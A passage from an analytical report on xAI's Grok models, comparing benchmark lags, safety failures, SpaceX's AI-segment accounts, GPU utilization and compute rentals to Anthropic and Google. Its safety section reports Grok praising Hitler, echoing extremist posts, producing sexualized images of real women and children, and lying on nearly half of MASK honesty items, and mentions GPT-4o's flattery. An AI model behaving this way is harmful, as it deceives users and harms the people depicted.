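| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | No estimate | Artificial Analysis index | 54 | Claude Fable 5, 60 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | No estimate | Artificial Analysis index | 61 | Claude Opus 5, 63 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | No estimate | GDPval | 1,695 | Claude Fable 5.1, 1,735 |

The scores for the first three models come from their developers. xAI advertised 84.6 percent for Grok 3 on GPQA Diamond, but it got that figure by having the model answer each question 64 times and taking the most common answer. With one attempt per question, Grok 3 beat OpenAI's o3-mini by about one question.

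The evidence for Grok 4 is better. Artificial Analysis ranked it first, slightly ahead of its rivals, and Scientific American reported that it was the best publicly available model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains ARC-AGI, tested Grok 4 itself after xAI contacted the foundation. Musk said that xAI had used ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as on Grok 3. Other laboratories had already published the basic method, so xAI could gain a lot by applying it on a very large cluster. This is perhaps the best evidence that capital can substitute for organizational depth. But OpenAI released GPT-5 less than a month later and took back the lead.

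Grok 4.1's success was even briefer. XAGI Labs' *xAI Grok 4.1* reports that the model reached first place on LMArena's text ranking, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it the next day. By January 2026, the top three models on the Artificial Analysis index came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI released Grok 4.3 in April. It scored 38 on the version of the index in use that July, 22 points below Claude Fable 5, which had led since June.

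xAI then caught up quickly. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) measured a gain of 16 points over Grok 4.3 in about ten weeks. Grok 4.5 had 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor. It was also the first model that xAI trained with Cursor, as Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reported. Five weeks later Grok 4.6 scored 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) described xAI as back at the frontier, behind only Anthropic.

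All eleven co-founders had left before any of this happened. The Penrose effect implies that losing them should have set xAI back for a year or more, so xAI's progress in the summer of 2026 is evidence against that prediction. The evidence is weaker because the base model for Grok 4.5 had finished training by late May, the founders may have made many of the design choices, and Cursor's staff and data helped. Still, the remaining staff could evidently finish a strong model and improve it within weeks.

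They also had more to work with than a new team would. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), engineers used Grok 4.5 to rewrite the worked examples used to train Grok 4.6, then filtered out bad ones with automatic checks. Each good model makes the next one somewhat easier to train, and older laboratories have had this advantage for longer.

### The lag in months

A lag shows more than a gap in points, because points mean different things on different tests. Here it is the time between the release of a Grok model and the release of the first rival that scored at least as high on the same version of the same test:

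lag = (Grok's release date − first matching rival's release date) ÷ 30.4 days

Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 62 on the same version of the index and took the lead on 9 June (Artificial Analysis, 2026), 64 days, or 2.1 months, before Grok 4.6's release.

| Model | Test | First rival to score as high | Days | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 1 | MMLU | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | 234 | 7.7 |
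| Grok 2 | GPQA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June 2024 | 54 | 1.8 |
| Grok 3 | GPQA Diamond | None released | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | Artificial Analysis index | None released | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | Artificial Analysis index | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 64 | 2.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | DeepSWE v1.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, about 10 July 2026 | 73 | 2.4 |

The lag figure for Grok 4.7 is the least reliable because it rests on one software engineering test, DeepSWE. Cursor's *Grok 4.7 の紹介* reports scores of 71 percent for Grok 4.7 and 72.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5, released a month before GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 70 percent in SpaceXAI's table for Grok 4.6. If it had scored one point higher, it would have matched Grok 4.7, and the lag would be 3.4 months. Grok 4.7 beat both GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1 on only two of the seven tests in Cursor's table.

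These lags are probably too short, because they compare only released models and laboratories often have better ones in-house. OpenAI announced a score of 87.7 percent on GPQA Diamond for o3 in December 2024, 59 days before Grok 3 came out, but did not release o3 until April 2025. Counting announcements, Grok 3's lag was at least 1.9 months. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) noted in August that the leading laboratories had more capable models waiting, some of which they considered too sensitive to release. xAI may also have had unreleased models, but it has usually rushed to release them.

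The lags also measure the gap only on release day. A developer that ships often, as xAI did that summer, stays closer to the frontier on average than one that has the same release-day lag but waits longer between models. *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (IANS, 2026) reports that Musk promised in June to release new models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of 2026. At most two releases over the next five months fit that description, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7. By early December, Grok 4.7's score on DeepSWE was below one OpenAI had reached almost five months earlier.

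Musk attributed the wait partly to xAI's replacing two existing software packages, JAX and SGLang, with its own C and C++ programs for reinforcement learning and for running models, EconoTimes reported. The company had also extensively revised its fine-tuning examples. xAI thus stopped to develop in-house tools and better data, which an older laboratory would already have. If the new software works well, later models may arrive faster.

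### The claim in SpaceX's prospectus

SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that Grok had reached frontier-level scores on GPQA Diamond faster after its first release than rivals' models had after theirs. Measured simply by elapsed time, this is true if 80 percent counts as frontier level for early 2025. xAI took 15.5 months from Grok 1 to Grok 3, while OpenAI took 26 months from the launch of ChatGPT to o3-mini, which fell just short of 80 percent. But the two models came out only 17 days apart, and most of the difference comes from OpenAI having started a year earlier.

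Starting later also gave xAI better chips, more published methods and rivals' models to distill. GPQA, the test SpaceX used to time OpenAI's progress, came out in November 2023, the same month as Grok 1. xAI therefore had the test from the start, while OpenAI spent its first year after ChatGPT without it.

The comparison also depends on which release counts as a company's first. Google reached 84 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, 24 months after it launched its Bard chatbot but less than 16 months after the first Gemini model. Counting from Gemini, Google took about as long as xAI. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released its first model in the same month as xAI and passed 80 percent after about 19 months, a little over three months longer than xAI took.

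xAI went from its founding to the frontier of a respected test in 23 months, which fits the prediction that a rich newcomer should get there within two or three years. A theory that newcomers need as long as the pioneers did would not have predicted this. But the test covers short questions with known answers, which make progress easy to measure. SpaceX's claim does not address whether xAI can stay at the frontier or how well its models do work that takes hours.

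### Where Grok trailed most

xAI's weakest area has been long work that a model does by itself, especially in software. Grok 4.20, which came out early in 2026, had a rating of 1,179 on the version of GDPval that Artificial Analysis (2026) ran at the time. Grok 4.3 raised this to 1,500, the largest improvement on any test in the index.

By July, four months after Musk conceded that xAI's coding tools lagged, Grok 4.5 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's measure of coding agents, level with GPT-5.5 and just below Fable 5. It cost $2.49 a task to run, compared with $5.07 for GPT-5.5 and $11.80 for Fable 5. In August, Grok 4.6 was rated second to Claude Opus 5 for office work, and it scored 88.4 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, in line with the leading models.

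Grok compared less well with its rivals on newer, harder tests. SpaceXAI's own table lists Grok 4.6 at 26 percent on Terminal-Bench 3.0, against about 34 percent for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Cursor reported 20.3 percent for Grok 4.6 and 37.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.7 closed the gap with GPT-5.6 Sol, but by then Fable 5.1 had reached 57.9 percent.

Artificial Analysis' index shows the same pattern. In September, the company replaced the index's old terminal test with Terminal-Bench 4.0 and added a test of office software whose tasks are private. It then listed GPT-5.6 Sol sixth, with 47 points, while Grok 4.6, which had tied with that model a month earlier, was not in the top six. Version 5 of the index gives equal weight to coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI* lists Grok 4.7 at 35 on this version. Its *Grok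 4.6* lists that model at 31, against a median of 43 for models costing more than a dollar per million tokens. Grok 4.6 scored 61 in August because the tests were easier, so only the comparison with other models matters. Grok 4.7 is also well below the median, although the price group includes much more expensive models.

The results on private tests count against one explanation, that xAI tunes its models to popular tests. On AA-Briefcase, a private test of office projects that take people weeks, Grok 4.6 was level with Fable 5. A second explanation is that xAI learns to do established kinds of work well but needs longer when the work changes. The theory of absorptive capacity predicts this, and the results on successive versions of Terminal-Bench fit it fairly closely. They can't settle the matter, because newer tests are also harder, and a slightly weaker model might fall further behind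 on a harder test because of the difficulty alone.

Performance on long agent tasks plausibly depends more on accumulated experience than performance on science questions does, because a developer has to build and check realistic tasks and learn from users where agents get stuck. Anthropic and OpenAI had been gaining that experience from their coding products while xAI was still building one. xAI bought some of it by acquiring Cursor. Grok's rapid improvement suggests that a developer can buy this kind of experience, at least when it can buy a whole company that has it. But some of the improvement came before Cursor's data arrived, and much of the gap on the hardest terminal tasks remained afterwards.

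Some kinds of professional work don't fit the pattern. In September, Grok 4.7 scored 64 percent on EEBench, a test of chip design, against 56.4 percent for Fable 5.1. It also did far better than Fable 5.1 on a test of legal work, though it completed only 19.6 percent of the tasks. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, notes that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month, beat Grok 4.7 at chip design. Musk had predicted in August that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models". Grok 4.7 scored higher than Astra on GDPval, according to Cursor's figures.

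By late November, no Grok model was in the top 15 for office work on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released in July, was fifteenth. No OpenAI model was on that list either, so it is a poor guide to who leads overall. But xAI had been second on an earlier version of the test in August. It then went three months without a much better model, and in that time five developers besides Anthropic passed it.

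Grok 4.5 also hallucinated more often than its predecessor. On Artificial Analysis's factual knowledge test, its accuracy rose from 35 to 52 percent, but its hallucination rate rose from 25 to 54 percent. Artificial Analysis describes this as common in larger models, which recall more facts but also answer with more confidence. A laboratory can train a model to decline to answer when it is uncertain, so the hallucination rate partly reflects what xAI chose to work on.

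### Safety testing and public failures

A laboratory can outsource much of its safety testing, but it needs its own routines for acting on the results and for checking each change to a live product. xAI's record in 2025 suggests its own routines were weak.

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's standing instructions and promised stricter reviews. On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and blamed a code change that was live for 16 hours and made Grok echo users' extremist posts. In both cases xAI did not catch the effects of a change before it reached the public, so the reviews promised in May had apparently not worked.

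xAI launched Grok 4 the next day. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* describes how users found that, when asked for an opinion on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, the model searched X for Musk's statements and answered accordingly. When asked for its surname and nothing else, it consistently replied "Hitler". xAI explained that the model had searched the web and found jokes about the earlier incident, and it changed the instructions. A few hours of testing with ordinary questions might well have caught the first problem.

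Researchers at rival companies objected that xAI had released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called this reckless, though he acknowledged that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems of their own. Boaz Barak of OpenAI made a similar criticism. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI seems to have done at least some of this testing, but it published no results until 20 August, six weeks after the launch. Until then, outsiders could not check the testing, although people were already using the model.

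On the same day, xAI published the final version of its risk management framework, which it had issued as a draft in February. The framework is more specific than some companies' policies because it sets numerical limits. A model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests xAI tests it on, and it should lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict what they believe. The MASK limit is very loose. xAI reported a rate of 43 percent for Grok 4 and 49 percent for Grok 4.1, so the newer model lied more often on the test and still passed.

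The most harmful failure began in late December 2025, when users of X had Grok edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to undress them or put them in sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days. xAI first restricted image editing on X to paying users and then, in mid-January, said it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors that Grok had generated.

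Inexperience is harder to blame for this, because other companies had blocked such edits for years and their methods were publicly known. xAI had already promoted a "spicy" mode for its image generator, so the weak limits were at least partly a choice. A different owner with the same money could have set stricter ones.

Older laboratories have had embarrassing failures too. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day after users taught it to post racist messages. In February 2024 Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people because it had produced historically absurd ones, including Black soldiers in Nazi uniform. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt something was off, but the company released the update anyway because its measurements looked good. Google also released Gemini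 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety report. Organizational depth evidently doesn't prevent mistakes, even when a company runs many tests. xAI's record looks worse mainly because it had three serious failures within eight months, two of them with much the same cause.

xAI claims improvement in its later documents. SpaceXAI said its testing of Grok 4.6 was its widest ever and included outside testers, but gave no results in the announcement. Osmani, a software developer who liked Grok 4.5 and used it for lower-stakes work, wrote that safety was the area he most wanted to see mature and that he hoped xAI would publish more. For Grok 4.7, xAI published a model card with safeguard results. According to Deutscher, the company says the model set records on two tests of how well models block malicious requests, one in biology and one in hacking. If so, xAI improved its defences against dangerous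 requests quickly once it put effort into them. Those tests don't cover the cause of the May and July 2025 failures, which was that nobody stopped a bad change before it reached millions of users.

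## Accounts and operating figures: what the money bought and how well it was used

Between the start of 2023 and the end of September 2026, the business that is now SpaceX's AI segment spent about $59 billion on buildings, power equipment and chips. By then it was also earning billions of dollars by renting many of those chips to rival laboratories. Company accounts make it fairly clear what the money bought, but it is harder to tell how well xAI used what it bought, because the best-known figure for that comes from a leaked memo.

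### What a frontier laboratory spends money on

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated the cost of developing several large models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Computing hardware made up 47 to 67 percent of the cost, research staff 29 to 49 percent, and energy only 2 to 6 percent. These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because budgets have grown enormously since. Most of the hardware cost probably went to experiments rather than final training runs, judging by Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI.

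xAI's spending seems to have leaned further toward machines. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, explains why the AI segment's research and development costs rose from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $5.1 billion in 2025. Of the extra $3.9 billion, $1.7 billion was depreciation on GPUs, $1.4 billion was other infrastructure and cloud computing, and only $0.8 billion was pay and overhead. Machines therefore took 80 percent of the increase. One would expect this of a newcomer that relies on capital, but older laboratories have also been spending much more on computing. Anthropic's prospectus, as summarized by 凤凰网, shows that it expects to pay SpaceX alone about $3.1 billion a month.

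### The accounts of SpaceX's AI segment

The segment includes the social network X, so its figures are not those of an AI laboratory alone. In 2023 and 2024, nearly all of its revenue came from X's advertising, subscriptions and data licensing. X also accounts for some of the losses. The segment lost $4.0 billion in 2023, but $3.8 billion of that was a write-down of the Twitter brand after Musk changed the network's name. The operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 includes $487 million in charges left over from his purchase of Twitter.

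Research and development spending is a better guide to xAI, because most of it goes to training Grok. It rose 27-fold, from $186 million in 2023 to about $5 billion in 2025, well above the $3.0 billion that SpaceX spent on developing its Starship rocket.

A company spreads the cost of lasting assets, such as chips, over the years it expects to use them. This yearly charge, called depreciation, counts toward its operating loss, instead of the full cost counting at the time of purchase. The segment's spending on such assets, or capital expenditure, was $12.7 billion in 2025. Its loss that year, leaving out depreciation and some other items, was $1.2 billion, so most of the cash went into assets it still owned at the end of the year.

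The table's figures up to March 2026 come from the prospectus. Second-quarter capital expenditure comes from S&P Global (2026) and second-quarter revenue from SiliconANGLE. The third-quarter figures come from EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Capital expenditure | Capital expenditure per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
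| 2023 | $2.96 billion | $0.46 billion | $0.16 |
| 2024 | $2.62 billion | $5.63 billion | $2.15 |
| 2025 | $3.20 billion | $12.73 billion | $3.98 |
| January to March 2026 | $0.82 billion | $7.72 billion | $9.44 |
| April to June 2026 | $2.56 billion | $15.8 billion | $6.17 |
| July to September 2026 | $7.56 billion | $16.44 billion | $2.18 |

In the first nine months of 2026, the segment's capital expenditure was about $40 billion, more than twice the total for the previous three years. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Epoch AI model that puts the cost of the Memphis sites, with 670,000 AI chips, at $48.7 billion. The segment's capital expenditure up to June 2026 was about $42 billion. SpaceX leases some equipment and X has costs of its own, so the two figures need not match, but they are close enough to suggest that most of the money went into the Memphis data centers.

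Revenue grew mainly because SpaceX began renting out computing power. In the second quarter, new cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion, leaving about $1.0 billion from everything else, including X and Grok. That remainder was roughly 30 percent more than the whole segment had earned a year earlier, which is respectable growth but tiny compared with the spending. If X and Grok earned about the same in the third quarter, about $6.6 billion came from rentals and from Cursor, which SpaceX had owned for only about half the quarter.

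The AI segment's operating loss shrank from $2.5 billion in the first quarter to $1.26 billion in the second, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that in the third quarter, AI revenue passed revenue from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and SpaceX as a whole made its first operating profit as a public company. But the AI segment was still spending more than two dollars on new assets for every dollar it took in.

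### How utilization affects a training run

A company can pay for a great deal of computing power and get little work out of it. The usual measure of how well chips are used is model FLOP utilization, the share of their peak arithmetic that does useful work. In practice, chips fall short of their peak because they sit idle waiting for data from memory, results from other chips, or engineers to restart failed jobs.

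The length of a training run in days is:

days = C ÷ (N × P × u × 86,400)

Here C is the number of operations the run needs, N is the number of GPUs, P is each GPU's peak in operations per second, u is the utilization, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. An Nvidia H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, which many laboratories have used for training. The table applies the formula to a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

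| Utilization | Days with 100,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 146 days |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 146 | 100,000 |
| 21% | 279 | 190,000 |
| 11% | 532 | 364,000 |

At 11 percent utilization, a run that should take less than five months takes almost a year and a half, and the resulting model would probably be out of date on release. A rich company can avoid the delay by using 3.6 times as many chips, which is a fairly pure case of capital substituting for organizational depth. The real cost is likely to be higher than the table shows, because bigger clusters are harder to use fully.

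### Where the 11 percent figure comes from

In April 2026, shortly after taking over as xAI's president, Michael Nicolls told staff in a memo that xAI was "clearly behind" its competitors and that the training performance of its compute was "embarrassingly low", according to Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*. He planned to improve that performance significantly within two months. The article gives no figure for training performance.

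The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* reported that xAI's model FLOP utilization had been about 11 percent in recent weeks, when the company had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. The source for the utilization figure was one anonymous person who had seen the data in an internal memo, though Nicolls's own words make it believable.

A GPU can be busy all day and still score 11 percent, but later reports mistook the figure for the share of chips in use. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* suggests that nearly half a million chips were idle. No laboratory gets close to 100 percent. A researcher at a rival firm told The Information that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to get past 40 percent, but also called 11 percent appallingly low.

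Wccftech gives a typical range of 35 to 45 percent, with Meta at 43 and Google at 46. Those two figures match the ones Meta published for Llama 3 in 2024 and Google published for PaLM in 2022. Each was for a single training run, so they probably don't describe everything the companies' chips were doing. It is unclear whether xAI's 11 percent refers to one run, all its training jobs or every chip it owned. An average that included small experiments and idle time would be lower than the figure for one carefully tuned run.

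The score also depends on the chip and the model. Reflection AI's Beam reached only 21 percent when running steadily, though its engineers seem to have been competent. Newer chips have much higher theoretical peaks that are hard to approach, and a model like Beam, which uses a small part of its parameters at a time, does less arithmetic relative to the data it moves. Measuring against the peak for 8-bit numbers, which is twice as high on an H100, would also halve the score. Compared with Beam, xAI was getting about half as much out of its chips, rather than a quarter. Nicolls also had some reason to make things sound bad, since a poor starting point makes a new manager look better.

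Even so, 11 percent is probably a sign of real trouble, which seems to have been more with software and people than with equipment. The Information found the figure surprising because xAI has a reputation for setting up its GPUs the way Nvidia recommends. It also points out that training is "bursty": chip use jumps while jobs are running and falls while researchers study the results and decide what to try next. A laboratory with few experienced researchers per chip will presumably have longer gaps between jobs.

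When Nicolls wrote his memo, the last co-founders had just left, including the head of pretraining. His replacement, Devendra Chaplot, had joined only the month before, and an engineer from SpaceX was taking over compute infrastructure. This fits the view that xAI had bought chips faster than it could build teams to use them. But nobody outside the company knows what utilization was before the founders began to leave, so the departures may not have caused the problem.

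Two months later, SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that it believed it had a "meaningful efficiency advantage" because it ran its models close to the hardware. The passage is mostly about serving users, while the memo was about training, so both could be true, but investors would have learned more from the memo. Wccftech reports that xAI was aiming for 50 percent, with no date. No later figure seems to be public. The company's decision to write its own programs for reinforcement learning and for running models may be an attempt to fix the problem.

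### The contracts with Anthropic and Google

In May 2026, about a month after Nicolls's memo, SpaceX agreed to rent computing power to Anthropic. The contracts covered about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs across Colossus and Colossus 2. Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online.

The terms SpaceX first published, on 20 May, let either side end the agreements on 90 days' notice (Willison, 2026). Its amended prospectus of 1 June allowed notice only after the first three months. The change protected both companies a little, but the agreements, described as lasting three years, still committed them to only about six months.

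Google followed in June. According to 凤凰网, which cites SpaceX's filings, Google will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) puts the monthly payment at roughly $800 million, but the filings are the better source.

Anthropic then rented much more. Its prospectus, filed in November, describes several agreements that the two companies signed or amended between May and October, which run into 2029 and could be worth up to $120.5 billion in total. Anthropic expects to have all of the capacity in December 2026 and to pay about $3.1 billion a month from then on, two and a half times the original rent. Neither side can cancel during the initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. After that, either can cancel on 90 days' notice.

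The agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter carried $14.1 billion in contracted sales, according to SiliconANGLE, but Anthropic's original rent alone would have come to almost $45 billion over three years. The $14.1 billion presumably leaves out most of what customers could still cancel at short notice.

Once both tenants pay in full, they will bring in about $4 billion a month, or $48 billion a year. That is roughly the cost of the entire Memphis project as of September, according to Epoch AI's model, although some of the rented chips may have arrived since then. S&P Global reports that SpaceX hoped to reach annualized revenue of $100 billion by the end of 2026. The two contracts would supply nearly half of that.

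One tenant, which SpaceX calls "Customer B," accounted for 19.5 percent of its revenue in the second quarter. The Next Web thinks this was Anthropic, and the revenue figures support that. SpaceX's three segments took in about $7.8 billion, and 19.5 percent of that is about $1.5 billion, almost all of what the new cloud agreements brought in. The analyst Craig Moffett has argued that SpaceX's expansion needs customers from outside the technology industry, EconoTimes reported, but SpaceX does not disclose its customers' industries in its filing.

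### What Musk told staff

Musk spoke to Cursor's staff by video on 14 August 2026, the day SpaceX completed its purchase of the company. He said that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he was not used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*.

The New York Times reported more on 23 November, citing internal messages and three people familiar with the matter. Musk had posted data in a group chat with hundreds of engineers to show they were behind. In August he briefly renamed the chat "Sell compute because we can't compete" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*, 2026). He also made some engineers justify their use of expensive GPUs in the chat every week. According to 凤凰网's summary, he warned that anyone who wasted GPUs while the company was behind could lose their job, and called such waste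 a betrayal of the team.

Faisal writes that Musk also told staff that the most important measure is how much money each chip earns, not how models score on benchmarks. He said companies that cannot cover the cost of their chips could go bankrupt or end up renting them out. By that measure, renting to competitors was a better use of many of SpaceX's chips than developing Grok.

Musk and Nicolls very likely believed what they said, although these remarks are not a sober assessment of xAI's position. Musk said much the same thing to Cursor's staff, whom he had no obvious reason to shame, and Nicolls had written it in April. But whoever briefly renamed the chat was probably trying to shame people into working harder. In the same month, Grok 4.6 came within two points of the top model on Artificial Analysis' index, so xAI could compete reasonably well on at least some measures.

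The press has sometimes overstated how much SpaceX's business has changed. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX makes more than half its money from renting computing power. 凤凰网 attributes that share to the whole AI division, which includes X, Grok and Cursor. Rentals alone may pass half once Anthropic and Google are both paying in full.

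### The cuts to Grok Imagine

Udinmwen presents November's cuts to Grok Imagine as part of the same shift, in which Musk sidelined the company's own projects while it earned billions from tenants. That is plausible, because generating video takes a lot of computing per user, and SpaceX can't rent out the GPUs it uses to make videos.

High rents may have decided Imagine's fate, but the project was in trouble and losing staff before Anthropic signed any rental deal. Business Insider reported in April that xAI had let go parts of its Imagine and Macrohard teams earlier in the year. Imagine had also lost its leader, Zhang, in March and drawn several government investigations.

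### Whether xAI could not use what it had bought

The memo and the rentals together could mean that xAI rented out its chips because it couldn't use them. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* describes the Anthropic deal as a way to earn money from idle capacity. If this explanation is right, xAI is a clear example of a company with more capital than it had the organizational depth to use.

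But low utilization does not leave chips spare, because a laboratory that uses only 11 percent of each chip's capacity needs more chips for a given training run. Renting a chip out makes sense only if the rent is worth more than what the laboratory's own staff would do with it. That may be because the staff would use it badly, rents are very high, or the company badly needs cash.

Rents seem to have been high. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) describes how short of computing power Anthropic was in spring 2026. Demand peaked when European and American users were both at work, and Anthropic had begun counting use during those hours more heavily against subscribers' limits. A company turning away paying customers can afford to pay a lot for chips that are ready to use.

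Anthropic's first contract works out to about $3,850 per GPU per month, or a little over $5 an hour. Google's works out to about $8,400 a month, probably for newer chips. Based on Epoch AI's model, the Memphis sites cost about $73,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the buildings and power equipment. At Anthropic's original rate, SpaceX would earn that back in only 19 months, not counting electricity, staff and interest.

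Morningstar calculates a much faster payback of 2.2 months, even at twice the cost that SpaceX disclosed, but the calculation must leave out most of the chips' cost. The original rent over 2.2 months comes to only $2.75 billion, or about $8,500 per GPU, which is too little for any company to buy and install them.

High rents and poor use of the chips are compatible explanations, because a chip is worth more to a company that uses it better. Suppose a tenant gets 40 percent utilization and xAI gets 11. The tenant would do 3.6 times as much work with each chip, and could pay a rent that xAI could not justify for its own use. At Anthropic's original rate, the example run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would cost about $1.9 billion at 40 percent utilization and $6.7 billion at 11 percent. Nobody outside Anthropic knows its utilization, so this comparison is only an illustration.

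Another explanation is that SpaceX rented out chips that were no longer much good for training. Tom's Hardware reported that Colossus had a mix of chip types, which made it inefficient for training Grok, and that xAI was moving to Colossus 2, whose chips were all of one generation. In a large training run, the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones. This matters much less for answering users' questions, because a company can spread that work over many separate groups of chips.

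That explains only part of the first contract. Colossus had about 220,000 GPUs, so even if Anthropic took every one, roughly 105,000 of its 325,000 must have been in Colossus 2, and Anthropic has rented much more since. xAI also created the mixture itself by filling the site with whatever it could get quickly. A slower builder might have ended up with a more uniform cluster.

SpaceX also needed cash. In the first quarter of 2026, it spent $7.7 billion on AI assets, while the entire company took in $4.7 billion. It was about to go public, and a large new source of revenue would help sell the shares. Alderson thought in June that the share sale, Anthropic's shortage and a real advantage in building data centers probably all played a part. The share sale cannot have been the whole reason, because SpaceX went public in June and kept renting more capacity to Anthropic until October. By then it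 needed cash just as much, since its AI capital expenditure had doubled.

SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that it had enough capacity to train and run its own models while renting chips to Anthropic, and that it could take chips back later if it needed them. It was training Grok 5 on Colossus 2 at the time. A company would say this in any case, but later events support it to some extent. xAI made its fastest progress in July and August 2026, after the first rentals had begun. If a shortage of chips had been holding xAI back, renting out hundreds of thousands of them should have slowed it down. However, Grok 5 has still not come out, and it isn't clear whether more chips would have helped.

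The same evidence suggests that xAI did own more computing capacity than it needed in the spring. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that Colossus had more capacity than Grok's users required. SpaceX reported about 117 million monthly users of Grok's features in March 2026, but only 1.9 million people were paying for a Grok subscription. The problem was mainly a lack of customers, which is different from a lack of skilled researchers. A laboratory with plenty of paying users can earn money from its chips even when its researchers have run out of good ideas.

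By August, xAI seems to have run out of spare chips. Musk would have had little reason to make engineers justify their GPUs every week if thousands had been idle. Once somebody is willing to pay $5 an hour for a chip, every experiment on it has a visible cost. That may well have cut waste, but it could also discourage the uncertain experiments a laboratory needs to find out what works, and so make it harder for xAI to build the experience it lacked.

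Renting computing power to competitors is not unusual. Google develops frontier models and sells computing power to Anthropic, and few people take that as a sign that Google can't use its own chips. But Google had a large cloud business long before it had Gemini, whereas xAI built Colossus to catch up with its rivals and rented out capacity only later.

The evidence therefore suggests that other laboratories could get more value from many of xAI's chips than xAI could, but it doesn't show that xAI was unable to use them. Part of the reason was probably that xAI lacked experienced teams, and part was that it lacked customers.

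### A rival as a tenant

Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, calls it a paradox that Musk's AI business earns so much by supporting the competitors it wants to beat. SpaceX relieved Anthropic's shortage of computing power, so some of the money Musk raised to overtake the leading laboratories has helped one of them stay ahead.

Anthropic takes a risk too, because a competitor owns machines that Anthropic needs to serve its customers. Musk could give notice once the initial periods end in early 2027, which would leave Anthropic three months to find hundreds of thousands of GPUs elsewhere. But SpaceX would lose its largest source of AI revenue while it is still spending heavily. In November it announced plans to invest $74 billion in data centers in Arizona and Texas.

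The rents have also made another attempt to catch up more expensive. If SpaceX took back 100,000 GPUs from Anthropic for a new Grok, it would lose about $4.6 billion a year in rent at the original rate. xAI had no tenants when it built its first cluster, so it only had to find the money for the chips. Now it also has to persuade SpaceX's shareholders that Grok is a better use of the chips than renting them to Anthropic.

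## Comparison with other well-funded newcomers

xAI's record alone can't show whether its troubles came from relying on money or from having Musk as its owner. Several other companies have tried to reach the frontier with a lot of money and hired experts, under very different owners. If they had similar troubles, Musk is probably not the main cause.

The table compares nine attempts. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had already employed AI researchers for years, so the table lists when their latest efforts began. The money column mixes funds raised with funds spent, and the staff numbers come from different dates, so only large differences are meaningful.

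| Company | Started | Money | Staff | Source of senior staff | Best model against the frontier of its month | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
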